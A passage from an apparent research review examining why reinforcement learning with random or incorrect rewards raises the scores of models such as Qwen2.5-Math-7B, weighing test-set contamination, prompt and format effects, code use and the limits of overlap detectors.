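They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems or 700 ten-step problems and tested it on another 300 of the same length. Few answers match a long decimal exactly, so for the correct-reward condition they gave partial credit for coming close:

reward = 1 − 0.5·min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5·min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the true one. The published formula also adds a tiny number to |b| to avoid dividing by zero. An answer that is off by 0.1 when b is 100 scores just under 0.95.

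With correct rewards, the model improved steadily, and its average reward eventually exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced small, unreliable gains on five-step problems, which faded on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen's gains come from overlap between test questions and training data, not from mathematical strength. Their experiment can't rule out mathematical strength, because RandomCalculation's problems differ in kind from MATH-500's as well as being new to the model. Qwen is good at school competition problems, whether through memory or skill, but gets steadily worse at arithmetic as the number of steps grows. Random rewards might bring out whatever ability the model already has, and fail on ten-step decimal arithmetic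 because it has little ability there.

Like Liu and colleagues, they found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from reinforcement learning only restores its score without a template. This is compatible with overlap between the test questions and the training data. Memorized questions could explain the model's 69% score on bare questions, and the template could explain why it scores only 49% with the usual prompt.

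### Gains without signs of overlap

A better test needs questions that are new to the model but that it can already answer fairly well. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; a different Wu) used tasks from KOR-Bench, a benchmark of puzzles with made-up rules. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete the text of a single question from the benchmark's Operation or Counterfactual sections, even when shown 80% of it. Yet both models usually got the right answer in at least one of several attempts, and the paper treats this as a sign that a task suits a model.

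| Model and task | Before | After random rewards | After correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen, Counterfactual | 17.2% | 30.8% | 79.6% |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama, Counterfactual | 86.4% | 87.2% | 88.8% |

Random rewards raised Qwen's score on Operation by 26 points, more than on MATH-500, so a large gain doesn't require training data that overlaps with the test questions. Llama gained almost nine points on Operation, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. Llama's gain on Counterfactual is too small to count as evidence.

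Most of the results fit the idea that random rewards work where the task suits the model, though the fit isn't perfect. Random rewards also raised Qwen's score by 8.7 points on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles that the authors class as poorly suited to Qwen. Part of the gain on Operation could come from better-formatted answers. Rewarding format alone raised Qwen's score there by 10 points and Llama's by 8.4, nearly as much as Llama gained from random rewards.

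The paper also gives strong evidence that code use is not a general explanation for the gains. Qwen2.5-7B used code in 89.1% of its MATH-500 answers before training. Random rewards raised this to 94.2% and wrong-answer rewards cut it to 28.1%, but final accuracy was almost the same, at 57.5% and 57.0% respectively. Llama wrote no code on Operation before or after training with random rewards. A researcher who studied only Qwen2.5-Math would have seen code use and accuracy rise together, and could easily have mistaken a pattern specific to that model for the cause.

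### Looking for remembered answers inside the model

Completion tests suggest that Qwen2.5-Math-7B has seen MATH-500, but they are not evidence that training with random rewards makes it use those memories. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence inside the model. They compared the original model with a version trained on uninformative rewards, and treated a question as leaked if the original got it wrong and the trained version got it right.

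Their tests suggest that the model starts to retrieve a remembered answer in layers 18 to 20, and that the layers just after them adapt to that signal. Resetting part of layers 18 to 20 to the original model's weights lowered the trained model's accuracy on leaked questions from 98% to 86% in MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% in MinervaMath. The reset hardly affected questions that both versions could solve, and it made no difference on LiveMathBench.

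The definition of a leaked question is too broad. It includes questions that the model failed at first because of a bad layout or bad luck and then answered correctly without remembering anything. The original model had to fail a MATH-500 question for it to count as leaked, yet the paper reports that it got 78% of these questions right in this experiment. Many of the original failures must therefore have depended on chance or on the test settings.

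Yan and colleagues also built a more selective test, in which a program weakens 50 neurons associated with retrieval only when a detector in layer 19 decides that a question looks leaked. The program intervened on 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions that the model had answered correctly, and the model then got 19 of the 79 wrong. Those 19 answers probably depended on the retrieval mechanism. The model still answered the other 60 correctly, either because it didn't need the mechanism or because the intervention was too weak to stop it. The remaining 49 questions were not tested this way because the program didn't intervene on them. It also never intervened on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

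Accuracy on LiveMathBench also rose slightly after training, even though the model couldn't complete the benchmark's questions. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues suggest that it had learned to lay out its solutions properly or to use abilities it already had. A format-only reward could produce this kind of gain without any memory of the test.

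### Random rewards as a probe

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the puzzling gains from random rewards as a measuring tool. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from what the model had already learned, from the prompt or from luck. The paper measures the gain as the average accuracy over repeated training runs minus the accuracy at the start.

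They applied it to saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its training, using newly generated school arithmetic problems. OLMo-2 was first trained on a huge collection of mostly web text, then on selected material that included data aimed at particular tasks, in a shorter stage called mid-training.

| Version of OLMo-2 | Accuracy before | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
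|---|---|---|---|
| End of the web-text stage | 2.5% | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| Shortly into mid-training | 13.5% | – | +26.8 |

Random rewards therefore began to produce gains on problems the model couldn't have seen, soon after it started training on task-focused material. This is good evidence that the gains don't require copies of the test questions in the training data. But practice on the same kind of problem is also a form of training overlap, and the timing suggests that it may explain the gains.

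The gain was unreliable. Of eight runs from the early mid-training version, four ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and these four account for most of the average gain. Across all 12 mid-training versions tested, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three versions. A researcher who does one or two runs could therefore easily miss a gain or find one by luck. This variation is a reason to be cautious about every earlier result in this dispute that rests on a few runs, including the claims that random rewards do nothing for OLMo or on RandomCalculation.

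In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later version gained more on average, 13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of answers and 4.5 against 0.6 with the other. Chen and colleagues' explanation, that strong models write fewer wrong answers that could be randomly rewarded, can't account for this difference, because both versions learned from the same answers.

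Even when random tokens replaced each question, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%, provided the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The random tokens contained no maths to learn from, so the model may have learned to respond to the instruction in the right way. Mao and colleagues accept that this change could be superficial.

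### What is left of each explanation

Shao and colleagues claimed that random rewards bring out something the model could already do, and this broad claim has held up well. Their example, code-like reasoning, does not explain the gains in general. Code probably helps Qwen2.5-Math to some extent, but other models improve without it, and Qwen2.5-7B improved by the same amount whether its use of code went up or down.

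Wu and colleagues' evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 in training is also convincing, and it makes MATH-500 a poor benchmark for studying Qwen's reasoning. This exposure may well have enlarged the gains there, but gains don't require it, given the results on KOR-Bench and on OLMo's fresh arithmetic problems.

The role of clipping is less settled, and *Checking the Checkers* calls the whole question open because the studies use different prompts, models and clipping settings. Prompt and format effects deserve more attention because they appear in nearly every experiment and could account for much of the gain. The ICML summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends training with uninformative rewards as a routine control. If a new method raises accuracy by 25 points and random rewards raise it by 21, the method itself may have added only about four points.

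### Copies, reworded copies and practice

Whether overlap matters, and which tests can find it, depends on what the model saw. The question about 2²⁴ has the answer 7, because n can be 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 24. A training set might contain any of the following:

| Training text | Can the model finish the test question? | What it gains on the test |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the question, with the answer | Probably | The answer |
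| A reworded copy: "16,777,216 is a whole number to the power n. How many values above 1 can n have?" | Probably not | The answer, if it recognises the question |
| Practice on the same task: the original question with 3²⁰ in place of 2²⁴ | Probably not | The method, but not the answer |

Partial-question completion is good at finding exact copies of test questions, but it can easily miss reworded ones because the model never saw the words it would have to reproduce. Searching the training data for matching strings has the same problem.

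Changing the numbers in a question helps to show whether a model has memorised the answer or can apply the method. A model that has only memorised "7" as the answer to a question about 2²⁴ will fail when the number becomes 2³⁶, because the answer is then 8. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy on common benchmarks when the numbers changed, so it can't just be repeating memorised answers. Many of its right answers may still come from training on very similar problems.

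They also found that the model stopped writing code when they retold the same problems as different stories. The typical wording of benchmark questions seems to trigger the code, perhaps because the model had seen many such questions with Python solutions. Familiar wording could then lead to both code and right answers, linking the two even if the code contributed nothing. Researchers could check this by giving the model several wordings of each problem and comparing answers with and without code within each wording.

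### Giving every model the same practice

A model trained on thousands of word problems may really be better at word problems, so training on the test task isn't cheating. But it confounds comparisons between models, because one model can score higher simply from having had more of this training. Researchers can rarely remove the training, because developers seldom publish their training data and it is hard to make a model forget a type of problem.

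Alternatively, researchers can train all the models in the same way on problems that resemble the test but don't overlap with it, then test them and compare the results. Models that had little earlier training on such problems should gain much more than models that had plenty.

*Mirage or Method?* shows how much a ranking can change, though it wasn't designed for this purpose. It trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same logic puzzles with correct rewards.

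| Task | Qwen before | Llama before | Qwen after | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% | 21.0% |
| Operation | 27.2% | 60.4% | 82.4% | 76.0% |
| Counterfactual | 17.2% | 86.4% | 79.6% | 88.8% |

On Operation, Llama's 33-point lead became a 6-point deficit. On Counterfactual, its lead shrank from 69 points to 9. The Llama model had already been trained to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not, so Llama's familiarity with this kind of request probably explains much of its original lead. On SynLogic, by contrast, two models that had seemed equally bad ended up more than 20 points apart.

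Mao and colleagues report a similar case, in which two versions of OLMo each initially solved 3.5% of arithmetic problems. After the same training with correct rewards, the best run of one version reached 8.5% and the best run of the other reached 55%. Giving models the same training can therefore reveal a difference between them as well as remove one.

The same step would be useful in studies of behaviour. If models that check their work are more accurate only because they have practised more, the link between checking and accuracy should weaken after every model has had the same practice. Researchers have to measure the behaviour before and after the practice, because practice can change it. For example, training with correct rewards cut Qwen2.5-7B's use of code on MATH-500 from 89.1% to 12.4%.

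A short period of equal practice may not make up for years of difference in training data, and the scores afterwards partly measure how quickly a model learns. A model that has memorised the test answers will still have them after the practice, so the test questions also need to be new.

### When an overlap test finds nothing

Overlap is especially hard to detect in reasoning models because they undergo further training after their first exposure to a text. Many detectors look for text that a model predicts unusually well. Yan and colleagues measured this predictability while training Qwen2.5-Math on wrong-answer rewards. On MATH-500, the answers became more predictable, but the full text, including the question, became less so. A detector that relied on the full text would therefore have found less evidence of overlap as training continued.

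Training on worked solutions can hide overlap in another way. A model that learns from long traces for the test questions also learns how to approach similar questions, and may become more confident on both. A detector that compares seen questions with unseen ones then finds little difference. Later training as a chat assistant also makes completion tests harder to use, because the model may respond to half a question by asking for the rest.

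Detection sometimes works. Yan and colleagues found the same signs of overlap in Qwen3-8B, a newer model, as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But a positive result is much more informative than a negative one. If a model completes over half of a benchmark's questions word for word, there are few explanations other than that it saw them in training. A model that completes none may never have seen them, but it may also have seen them reworded, or later training may have made them harder to recite.

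A clean result on a completion test can be uncertain, as with MinervaMath. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of the benchmark's 272, so the test found almost no contamination. Yan and colleagues still treat MinervaMath as one of their two main examples of overlap, because accuracy on it changed so much in training. Their layer reset also lowered accuracy more on MinervaMath than on MATH-500. Either the completion test missed reworded copies, or those layers do something other than retrieve memorized answers.

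A clean result is therefore good evidence that the model is not reciting the test word for word. It is only weak evidence that the model has not seen reworded copies of the questions, and almost no evidence that it has not practised the same task. To check for those, researchers need questions written after the model's training ended, or a model such as OLMo, whose training data they can inspect.
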